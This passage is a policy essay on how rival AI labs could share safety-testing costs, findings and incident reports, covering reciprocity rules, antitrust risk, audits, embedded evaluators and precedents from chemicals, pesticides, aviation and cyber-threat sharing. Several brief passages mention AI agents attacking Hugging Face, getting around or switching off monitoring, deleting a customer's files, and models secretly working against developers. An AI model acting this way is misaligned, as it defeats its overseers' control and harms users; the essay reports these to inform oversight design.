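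Most players would have gone ahead with one or a few people missing, but in groups of every size a minority would not. Since the vote had to be unanimous, one objection was enough to stop the group. If each member has a 10% chance of objecting, three members all agree 73% of the time, seven 48% and eleven 31%. Larger groups also almost never got everyone to volunteer, and a failed vote changed fewer minds among those who had stayed out than it did in smaller groups.

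How much an organisation asks of its members may also affect how many join. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required members to take full account of their benefits to one another.

A group of three AI firms is closer in size to the groups that succeeded. Managers may be less willing than students to turn down a profitable deal because someone else gets more. But a rival that saves $4 million by free riding may use the money to win a firm's customers. That gives AI firms a business reason to refuse, which the students didn't have.

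### Receiving in proportion to what a firm gives

Reciprocity excludes firms to varying degrees. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The agreement OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating would work similarly.

A larger group needs a rule that ties what each firm can see to what it shares. Suppose six firms each have ten safety findings they could share. Sharing a finding costs a firm $100,000 in staff time and legal review, and the finding is worth $50,000 to each of the other five. If members can see every shared finding regardless of what they contribute, no firm shares anything. Under a reciprocity rule, a firm that shares a tenth of its findings sees a tenth of everyone else's. If the others share all their findings, each finding a firm shares gives it access to five of theirs,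 worth $250,000, so it shares all ten.

If the others share only two findings each, however, sharing one gives a firm access to just one more, worth $50,000, and it's better off sharing nothing. The rule works only if a firm expects the others to share an average of at least four each. Organisers could meet this condition by requiring every new member to share at least four findings on joining.

To give full access only to firms that share all their findings, the organisers would still have to know how many findings each firm has. A firm that has ten but admits to only five gets full access after sharing five, which saves it $500,000. If access depends on the number of findings shared instead, a firm can split one into several or send in trivial ones, and a small developer with little to report loses access to results it could use. The organisers could set each firm's quota by its revenue,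 but a large firm with few problems might run out of useful findings before meeting its quota.

Reciprocity gives a firm a reason to keep contributing after it has joined. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although most leading labs had given such access voluntarily for two years. In a reciprocal arrangement, a firm that stopped giving access would not see the others' results until it started again. Organisers should still send it urgent warnings, for the same reason that they should send them to outsiders.

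### The cartel objection

A group that can withhold benefits from outsiders can also use that power against competitors. Suppose a smaller developer would pay the group $1 million for a safety certificate and then win business that now earns the members $3 million. The members would lose $2 million by admitting it, so they have a reason to refuse even if its models are as safe as theirs and customers would benefit.

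This worry underlies the "cartel" accusation by Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect. In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report that he wants the public and government to lead, in consultation with industry. He could be right about the incentives of the labs he criticises, even though Cohere competes with them.

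The argument became more heated in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He wrote that the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Giving his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic, he objected to companies asking for an exemption while also lobbying for regulations that would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

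By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no legal need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals helping each other on safety.

Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were talking about different things. The firms' discussions appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei also wanted firms to coordinate their pace. By October the industry seemed to be asking for more. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow down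 together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without weighing their benefits. A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output. Firms that fund safety research together but set their own development timetables face much less legal risk, because a court would probably weigh the benefits of the research against any harm to competition. A March 2026 Lawfare article suggested that the federal agencies could issue guidance to confirm this for good-faith safety research.

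A pooled test suite therefore probably doesn't need a waiver, but withholding a certificate could still lead to a lawsuit. In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused its product a seal of approval. The company alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas suppliers would not serve burners without the seal. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting any developer take the tests for a fee that covers the cost, and by having people who don't work for the members decide who passes.

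### Cost reports and a neutral intermediary

The payment rules create a separate legal risk because they require competitors to report their costs. Competition authorities worry most about current or planned figures for individual firms, especially when a few competitors exchange them directly. Competitors could learn a great deal about a firm's prices from what it spends on computing for each customer request, but little from what it spent on last year's biology trial. A claim about the cost of delay is also sensitive because competitors could use it to estimate a release date.

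Congress may not remove this risk even if it acts. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As NDTV Profit describes the proposal, none of these categories covers members' costs.

Guidance that US agencies issued for healthcare in 1996 suggests what makes an exchange less risky. The agencies normally did not challenge a survey of prices and costs if an independent party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with no provider supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees anything. Three AI firms couldn't meet the last condition anyway. If firm A knows that its own cost of taking part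 is $2 million and learns that the three firms' average is $1.33 million, it can work out that B and C's costs total about $2 million.

A neutral intermediary, such as an accounting firm, can collect the reports, apply the payment rule and tell each firm only the decision and its own payment. Serial cost sharing requires even less disclosure, because no firm has to state its costs. The intermediary asks A, B and C whether each would pay $2.67 million and, if one refuses, asks the other two whether each would pay $4 million. If all three accept the first request, B learns only that the suite is worth at least $2.67 million to A and to C.

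Using an intermediary doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. Competitors who coordinate prices or release dates through a shared accountant are still coordinating them. The accountant's contract should therefore limit the accountant to dividing the testing bill and forbid passing one member's figures or plans to another.

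## Checking reported costs and capabilities

The theorems assume that nobody can check what a firm reports. But a neutral accountant who collects the firms' cost figures could also ask for the invoices and timesheets behind them. If the firms have agreed to fines for false reports, the payment rule no longer has to keep them honest on its own.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

Suppose an audit catches a false report with probability p, and the firm then pays a fine F, which includes any savings it has to give back. Lying loses the firm money on average once pF is more than the firm gains by lying. Under the proportional split, firm A could save about $930,000 by claiming a cost of $4 million instead of $2 million. If the accountant audits one report in four and always spots the lie, the fine has to be more than $3.73 million.

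That fine would be too small to deter a bigger lie. A could claim a cost of $6 million and save $2.33 million, and the firms would still fund the suite. A fine of four times the overstated amount solves this. With one report in four audited, each dollar that A adds to its reported cost raises its expected fine by a dollar, which is more than the lie saves. The fines should go to someone outside the group. Otherwise, members would profit from finding fault with each other.

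Audits could help most in large groups. The earlier group of 100 firms could agree to buy the suite only 1.6% of the time. If audits showed which firms had high values, the organisers could charge those firms more and buy the suite almost every time. But the auditor would need to see what makes the values differ, which is easier if the firms differ in their costs than in their gains. Audits also would not bring in a firm like C, which gains more by staying out.

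### Audit costs, capped fines and honest mistakes

Raising the fine is cheaper than auditing more often. At an assumed $100,000 per audit, checking a quarter of the reports from three firms costs an average of $75,000 a year. If the firms won't accept a fine above $2 million, the accountant has to check at least 47% of reports, which raises the average to about $140,000 a year. That is still small compared with the $4 million the firms gain from the suite. But if the fine can't exceed $900,000, A profits from misreporting even if the accountant audits every report.

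Large fines may well be impractical. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far larger than the likely harm, and a firm could leave a voluntary arrangement rather than pay. The organisers could ask for a deposit, but a large one might put firms off joining.

Honest firms also make mistakes. Suppose A's honest cost estimates differ from the audited figure with a standard deviation of $500,000, and the organisers allow for this by fining a firm only if its report is more than $1 million too high. An honest firm then fails 2.3% of audits, while a firm that deliberately adds $500,000 fails 16%. If a quarter of reports are audited and the fine is $3.73 million, adding $500,000 saves A about $200,000 and raises its expected fine by only about $130,000. The allowance that protects honest firms therefore makes moderate exaggeration profitable.

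Test results are uncertain too, since a dangerous model can pass a test by luck. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines when penalties based on uncertain results can keep out every provider that breaks a rule without driving away any that follow it. In one version, the regulator gives each provider a credit, then charges a penalty based on its test results, up to a maximum. Providers that break the rule stay out if their expected penalty is at least as large as the credit. With a credit of $1 million and a maximum penalty of $5 million, the tests would have to detect violations at least 20% of the time.

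The paper proves that, apart from a technical condition, such penalties can work only if every random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rule. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85% of dangerous biological requests and more than 85% of dangerous cyber requests. One model refuses 80% of the biological requests and all of the cyber ones, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random will refuse 90% of each kind and pass. A regulator that penalises those results will also penalise a provider whose single model refuses 90% of each. The theorem assumes that the regulator sees only the models' behaviour. An evaluator with access to the provider's systems could also see which model answered each request.

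### Sharing the cost of chemical studies in Europe

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires competing firms to share safety studies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and companies with the same substance register jointly. By the last major deadline, in May 2018, more than 13,000 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances. Usually one company leads the registration, and the others buy a "letter of access" that lets them rely on the studies.

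REACH requires companies to share costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, but the seller of a letter of access knows far more about the costs than the buyer. They commonly dispute lump-sum prices, administrative fees and charges for studies the buyer doesn't need. In 2016 the European Commission issued stricter rules, Implementing Regulation 2016/9, and acknowledged in the preamble that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that small and medium-sized firms had suffered most. This is evidence that the system disadvantaged smaller firms, but it doesn't show how much sellers had inflated their prices.

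Under the 2016 rules, a data-sharing agreement must list the cost of each study and the legal requirement it meets, and must list and justify administrative costs separately. Each company pays only for what its own registration requires, and if the companies can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares. The agreement must also normally provide for refunds when other companies join. For example, if four companies each paid €25,000 towards a €100,000 study, a fifth company joining later would pay €20,000, and each of the first four would get €5,000 back.

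These rules help less with old studies whose owners no longer have the invoices.

When talks fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA, which judges whether each side made every effort to reach a fair agreement. If the owner of the data is at fault, ECHA can let the newcomer rely on the disputed studies, at least those that involved tests on vertebrate animals. ECHA does not set the price, but the owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court. For a €90,000 study with a single owner, an equal share would be €45,000. If the newcomer is at fault, it has to go back to negotiating. An owner who stalls therefore risks losing control over access to the studies, but the two firms may still disagree about the price after ECHA's decision.

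### Paying for a rival's pesticide data in the United States

US pesticide law (FIFRA) goes further by letting a company rely on a rival's studies without the rival's consent. A company must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety evidence to sell a pesticide. Later applicants can cite studies the EPA already holds if they offer to compensate the company that submitted them. The right to compensation lasts 15 years, and for a new active ingredient, others normally need the first company's permission to cite its studies for the first ten years. In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office reported more than 16,000 registered pesticides, though not all of them rely on another company's data.

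If the two companies haven't agreed on a price 90 days after the offer, either can begin binding arbitration. They split the arbitrators' fees equally, and a court can overturn the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The EPA does not delay the newcomer's registration during the dispute. An owner who refuses to take part loses the right to compensation, and a newcomer who refuses can lose its registration, so neither has much to gain by stalling.

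FIFRA has no formula for what a company must pay to rely on another company's test data. The companies often disagree about whether to split the cost equally or by market share, and whether to add interest or a reward for the risk the first company took. In an early arbitration between Stauffer Chemical and PPG Industries, the arbitrators looked beyond the cost of the tests and counted what PPG gained by reaching the market sooner. The sums can be large. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984, was about whether the government could use data that Monsanto had submitted under FIFRA. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on that data. A single rival that relied on all of it and paid half the cost would have owed more than $11.8 million.

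Companies often settle in private, so it is hard to tell how often owners inflate their claims. Uncertainty about the price can be enough to keep a firm out, because the firm may not learn the price until after it enters the market. Suppose entry is worth $3 million to a newcomer and the arbitrators are equally likely to award $1 million or $6 million. The average award is $3.5 million, so the newcomer stays out, although it would have paid a fixed price of $2 million.

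AI firms that share tests could copy REACH's itemised bills and refunds, and FIFRA's rule that a newcomer gets access first and settles the price later. They should also agree on a formula or a maximum price in advance. Both laws put pressure on companies that a voluntary arrangement doesn't, because companies can't legally sell their products without registering them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

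Invoices don't show what a model can do, so to check a firm's claims about capabilities, outsiders have to test its models, including the ones it hasn't released. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some outsiders do this from inside the company.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even the architecture if the need is great enough. The six also may not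 share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights than METR. It is setting up three tiers, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's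 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

The table compares the three clearest sets of terms. The details about Apollo come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and those about Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it may see | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems; approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
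| What it may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports, but nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | A report under its own editorial control, but no results about internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

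All three evaluators can tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions or seem excessive. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these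 relationships over time. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes.

These restrictions lower p in the audit condition. If Apollo has an 80% chance of hearing about a false claim from an employee, but only a 50% chance of then being able to confirm and publish it, the chance of exposing the claim is 40%. The penalty, F, is also uncertain, because it is probably mainly embarrassment rather than a fine. An evaluator may also hesitate to embarrass a company that decides whether to invite it back. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts worry about this dependence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

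Evaluators with good access can still miss what matters. METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

### Claims that evaluators can check

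Evaluators have already tested one important claim about capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 described as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A fine for false statements wouldn't have applied to the public wording, because 1.97 is less than 2. An evaluator with access to both versions was able to tell the public what that wording left out.

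METR then spent 11 weeks on a fuller study, separate from its new role inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If firms agreed to slow down once the speed-up reached 2, no one could tell from this estimate whether Anthropic had passed the limit. Staff who used its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive on average. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because individual productivity isn't the same as the rate at which models improve. But a firm that relied on its staff's impressions could honestly report its progress and still badly mislead others.

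Evaluators can also test a firm's safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A finding like this gives the firm a private benefit that partly offsets the cost of letting evaluators in.

In a pooled arrangement, an evaluator could answer questions that firms have reason to avoid answering, such as whether B's model is strong enough to be dangerous. That affects how much A gains from the $8 million suite. An evaluator inside B could give A a yes or no without revealing how the model works. It could also check that B had submitted its strongest model rather than an early version that would score below a threshold.

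One evaluator can check several rivals. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). But The Indian Express reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder to compare the labs.

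Several evaluators could instead study the same model separately. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reward people for honest work by comparing their reports, even if nobody learns the true answer. The method learns over many rounds what to expect from each person, so it would suit routine tests better than a single investigation.

### Lost lead time and other hidden costs

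The public often has to take an evaluator's word for what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company refused to supply the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on Anthropic's behalf that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

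The redactions may be justified, but an outsider can't easily tell. A secret's value to rivals depends on what they already know, and Anthropic doesn't know that for certain either. Suppose a training method would save a rival six months if the rival hadn't discovered it, and no time if it had. An evaluator at Anthropic can see the method but can't estimate how much Anthropic would lose by disclosing it without knowing whether the rival already has it. An evaluator who had worked at both companies might know, but confidentiality rules would probably forbid them from saying. So even an embedded evaluator can't fully check a firm's claim that disclosure would shorten its lead by six months.

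Evaluators can partly check a firm's claims about delay. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, gives the months in which three unreleased models finished training. If a firm says that a 30-day review is holding up a product, an evaluator can check whether the model was ready when the review began. If the engineers needed another 20 days to finish it, the review delayed the product by at most 10 days. At the earlier figure of $1 million of profit a day, the most the firm could have lost falls from $30 million to $10 million. But the $1 million is a forecast of what customers would have paid, and the firm can choose an optimistic one.

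Organisers could pay firms a rate fixed in advance for each day of delay that an evaluator confirms. A firm would then gain nothing by exaggerating its lost profits. But if the rate were $500,000 a day and a firm lost $1 million a day, a confirmed delay of 10 days would still leave it $5 million worse off, which might keep it from joining.

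## Getting firms to share incidents

An auditor can compare a firm's cost report with its invoices, but an incident report is much harder to check. The firm is describing its own failure, the records are usually on its own computers, and a firm that hides an incident looks just like a firm that had none. If firms have one serious incident a year on average, an honest firm will have none in 37% of years, so a year without a report is only weak evidence that the firm is hiding something. Five years without a report would be stronger evidence, because an honest firm would have less than a 1% chance of going that long without an incident, but by then the firm will have replaced its models several times.

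### What a firm gains and loses by reporting

Suppose one of six firms finds that its AI agent has got around a type of monitoring that all six use. Knowing this is worth $500,000 to each of the other five, or $2.5 million in total. Writing the report costs $200,000 in staff time. If the news gets out, customers may leave, someone may sue, and rivals may learn how the firm builds its agents. If a leak would cost $20 million and has a 10% chance of happening, reporting costs the firm $2.2 million on average, including staff time. The six firms together would be $300,000 better off if it reported, but the firm has no reason to report.

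The others could pay the firm $2.3 million to report, but payments on that scale would encourage firms to exaggerate minor incidents or invent them. Better confidentiality is cheaper. If the chance of a leak falls to 1%, reporting costs the firm only $400,000, and a reciprocity rule could then be enough to persuade it.

Firms have reason to worry that what they share will leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that in 2003 Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a US centre that collects reports of security flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed its findings to potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

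### When shared information replaces a firm's own spending

Sharing also affects how much firms spend on protecting themselves. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this with two firms that can share part of what they learn from their security spending. In the model, sharing costs nothing, and neither firm gains when the other is breached.

For example, suppose each firm would lose $121 million if attackers stole its model. If it spends x million dollars on security, the chance of a theft is 1/(x + 1). A firm on its own spends $10 million, which leaves a 9.1% chance of theft and an expected loss of $11 million, so its total expected cost is $21 million.

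If each firm shares half of what it learns, then in the simplest version of the model, every dollar one firm spends protects the other as much as 50 cents of the other's own spending. Each firm then spends $6.67 million and gets the equivalent of $3.33 million from the other. The chance of theft is still 9.1%, but each firm's total cost falls to $17.67 million.

The result changes if shared information provides a separate layer of protection, so that the chance of theft is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where y is the information received. If firms again share half their information, each spends $4.9 million, and the chance of theft falls to 4.9%.

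Sharing can also make a firm less safe. In another example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it loses. But if a breach at an AI firm would also harm the public, an arrangement that saves its members money could leave everyone else at slightly greater risk. Organisers should therefore watch whether members cut their own testing after they join.

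A firm's own spending falls in all these cases because Gordon and colleagues assume that a partner's information never makes that spending more productive. They note that firms would spend more if it did, but they consider that case unrealistic. It seems more plausible for AI incidents, because a firm that learns that a rival's agents switched off their monitoring may start looking for a problem it didn't know it had.

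Even when sharing is free, each firm in the model wants to stop. In the simplest version, if the first firm shares nothing, the second must spend the full $10 million on its own protection. Half of that spending still benefits the first firm, which now needs to spend only $5 million instead of $6.67 million. The second firm has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each spends $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues proved that when firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

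The proposed remedy works like a Groves payment. The organisers charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed amount equal to what they would expect those losses to be if both firms behaved efficiently. In the simplest version, with full sharing, each firm would receive $7.8 million a year and pay $121 million if attackers robbed its partner. Each firm would then have as much reason to prevent its partner's losses as its own.

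But the remedy works only if the organisers know when a theft has happened. A firm facing a $121 million charge would gladly pay its partner to keep quiet, so there must first be a way to get firms to report incidents.

### How competition changes the answer

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares loses some business because its flaws may become known. Sharing also makes the rival's product safer and more attractive, which can help the firm that shares, even though the two compete.

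A firm can earn more by sharing an incident even if sharing lowers its own demand and raises its rival's. Suppose two firms would each have 100 units of demand if both gave their products away. A firm loses 1 unit for each dollar it adds to its own price and gains half a unit for each dollar its rival adds. With no production costs, each charges $66.67 and earns $4,444. If the first firm shares an incident, then at the same prices its demand falls by 1 unit and its rival's rises by 5. The rival raises its price to $69.20, which sends some customers back to the first firm. The first firm can then charge $66.80 and earn $4,462, which is $18 more than before.

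If the products were less similar, so that a firm sold only a fifth of a unit more for each dollar its rival added to its price, the same disclosure would cut the first firm's profit from $3,086 to $3,058. This is why Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share more when they compete more closely. Larger firms also share more because they benefit on more sales. Sharing and investment reinforce each other in the model, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both.

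These results can reverse if the shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer. In the first example, the firm that shares would lose money if the information cut its rival's cost by more than $1 a unit, because the rival would then raise its price by less. An AI firm may therefore be willing to tell a rival about a flaw that needs only one repair, but reluctant to share a method that filters dangerous requests at a lower cost per request.

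Whether firms share incidents also depends on how customers react. If customers take one firm's incident as a sign that all AI is unsafe, sharing reduces both firms' sales, and in the model neither firm shares anything. Firms also want confidentiality because it protects them from leaks, but customers can't reward a safer product if they never hear about the sharing. Organisers could publish the list of members and a summary of the repairs those members have made.

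In this model, part of the gain from sharing comes from charging customers higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still found that sharing makes society better off, and that firms left to themselves share too little. They warned that the benefit to society would shrink if members also used their meetings to fix prices.

### Checking reports against one another

When several firms measure the same thing, organisers can check each firm's data against the others'. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) presents a way to do this without payments.

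Suppose six firms want to know how long novices take on average to complete a laboratory task. Each measurement costs $1,000. Individual results have a standard deviation of 30 hours, and each firm counts every unit of squared error in its estimate as a $1,000 loss. A firm working alone would take 30 measurements, and its total cost, including the loss from error, would be $60,000. If all six cooperated fully, each would take about 12 measurements and share them, and its total cost would be $24,500.

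But if the other five do their part, a firm that measures nothing has a total cost of only $14,700. The organisers could refuse to send data to any firm that submits fewer than 12 measurements, but a firm could invent 12, collect everyone else's data and leave the invented ones out of its own estimate.

Under the mechanism, the organisers check each firm's submission by comparing its average with the average of a random sample of the other firms' measurements. They send the firm that sample unaltered, but add random noise to the rest of the others' data before sending it. The bigger the gap between the two averages, the more noise they add. A firm that invents its data doesn't know what the others found, so its average will probably be further from theirs and it will get noisier data back. Taking more real measurements narrows the gap on average. Chen and colleagues proved that if the others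 take the recommended number of measurements and report them honestly, a firm does best by doing the same.

They also proved that the total cost to all firms, including the loss from error, is at most twice the lowest possible. For groups of four or fewer, the organisers simply pool the data, because free riding does little damage there. The formulas give the following results for six firms:

| | Measurements per firm | Total cost to the six firms |
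| --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm works alone | 30 | $360,000 |
| Simple pooling, with free riding | 5 | $210,000 |
| Cross-checking | 12 | $234,000 |
| Full cooperation | 12 | $147,000 |

Cross-checking gets firms to collect more data than simple pooling does, but the noise it adds wastes much of that data, so in this model it does better than simple pooling only with ten or more firms. A group the size of the Frontier Model Forum would do better to audit the measurements. If firms can't invent data, the organisers can reach the lowest possible cost by requiring 12 measurements from each member.

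Incidents are even less suitable for cross-checking. The method assumes that every firm samples the same quantity, so an honest firm's results should resemble the others'. But one firm's incident may be a stolen model and another's an agent that deleted a customer's files. The most valuable report may be the first of its kind, and a rule that punishes differences would punish the firm that sent it. The method would work better for things that several firms see often, such as how frequently a known jailbreak succeeds against the same open-source model.

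Organisers can estimate how many incidents a firm had by comparing its reports with what outsiders find. Suppose a firm reports ten incidents in a year, and customers and researchers independently discover five, two of which the firm reported. This suggests that the firm reports about 40% of its incidents and had about 25 in total. The true number is probably higher because a firm is more likely to report an incident that outsiders could discover anyway.

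### What pilots get for reporting their mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514, but the airline shared the information only internally. Flight 514 crashed that December, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It is probably the best-known example of people voluntarily reporting their own mistakes.

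According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

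Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA asked NASA to collect them because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage pilots from trusting the system. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the pilot as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that would reveal who was involved.

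By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 aviation safety reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023. This rise can't show whether flying is becoming more dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based only on how common such reports are.

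AI firms could copy parts of this system, but they differ from pilots in two important ways. The system protects individuals, who mostly fear losing their licences, while an AI firm also fears lawsuits and lost customers, and no regulator can protect it from those. Removing names may also fail to hide which of six AI firms sent a report, though it works for pilots because there are many thousands of them. The organisers could wait until several firms have reported similar incidents and then describe them together, but that would delay the warning.

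The protection is also valuable only because the FAA would otherwise punish some violations. If a pilot has a 20% chance of getting caught and a suspension would cost $10,000, filing a report is worth an expected $2,000. A regulator that rarely punishes AI firms has much less to offer in return for a report.

### Falling participation in cyber-threat sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme shows that legal protection may not be enough. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it as a free, voluntary service through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks in a form that computers can read. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

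| Year | Participants | Items shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, which supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company's items, the 2024 total would have been no more than about 2.3 million. The earlier collapse happened mainly because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. The number of items is therefore a poor measure of how widely participants share.

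The law behind the programme protects private companies from liability when they share this information under its procedures. That protection was in force throughout the decline, so fear of lawsuits can't easily explain it. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) gave the protection's expiry date as 30 January 2026, though information shared before then would still be covered.

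Free riding may be part of the explanation, because a participant can receive the data without contributing. But the DHS inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, according to The Record. Participants' opinions of the service are hard to judge, because only ten of the 135 the inspector general's office asked for feedback replied. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but people who had stopped using it were probably less likely to answer.

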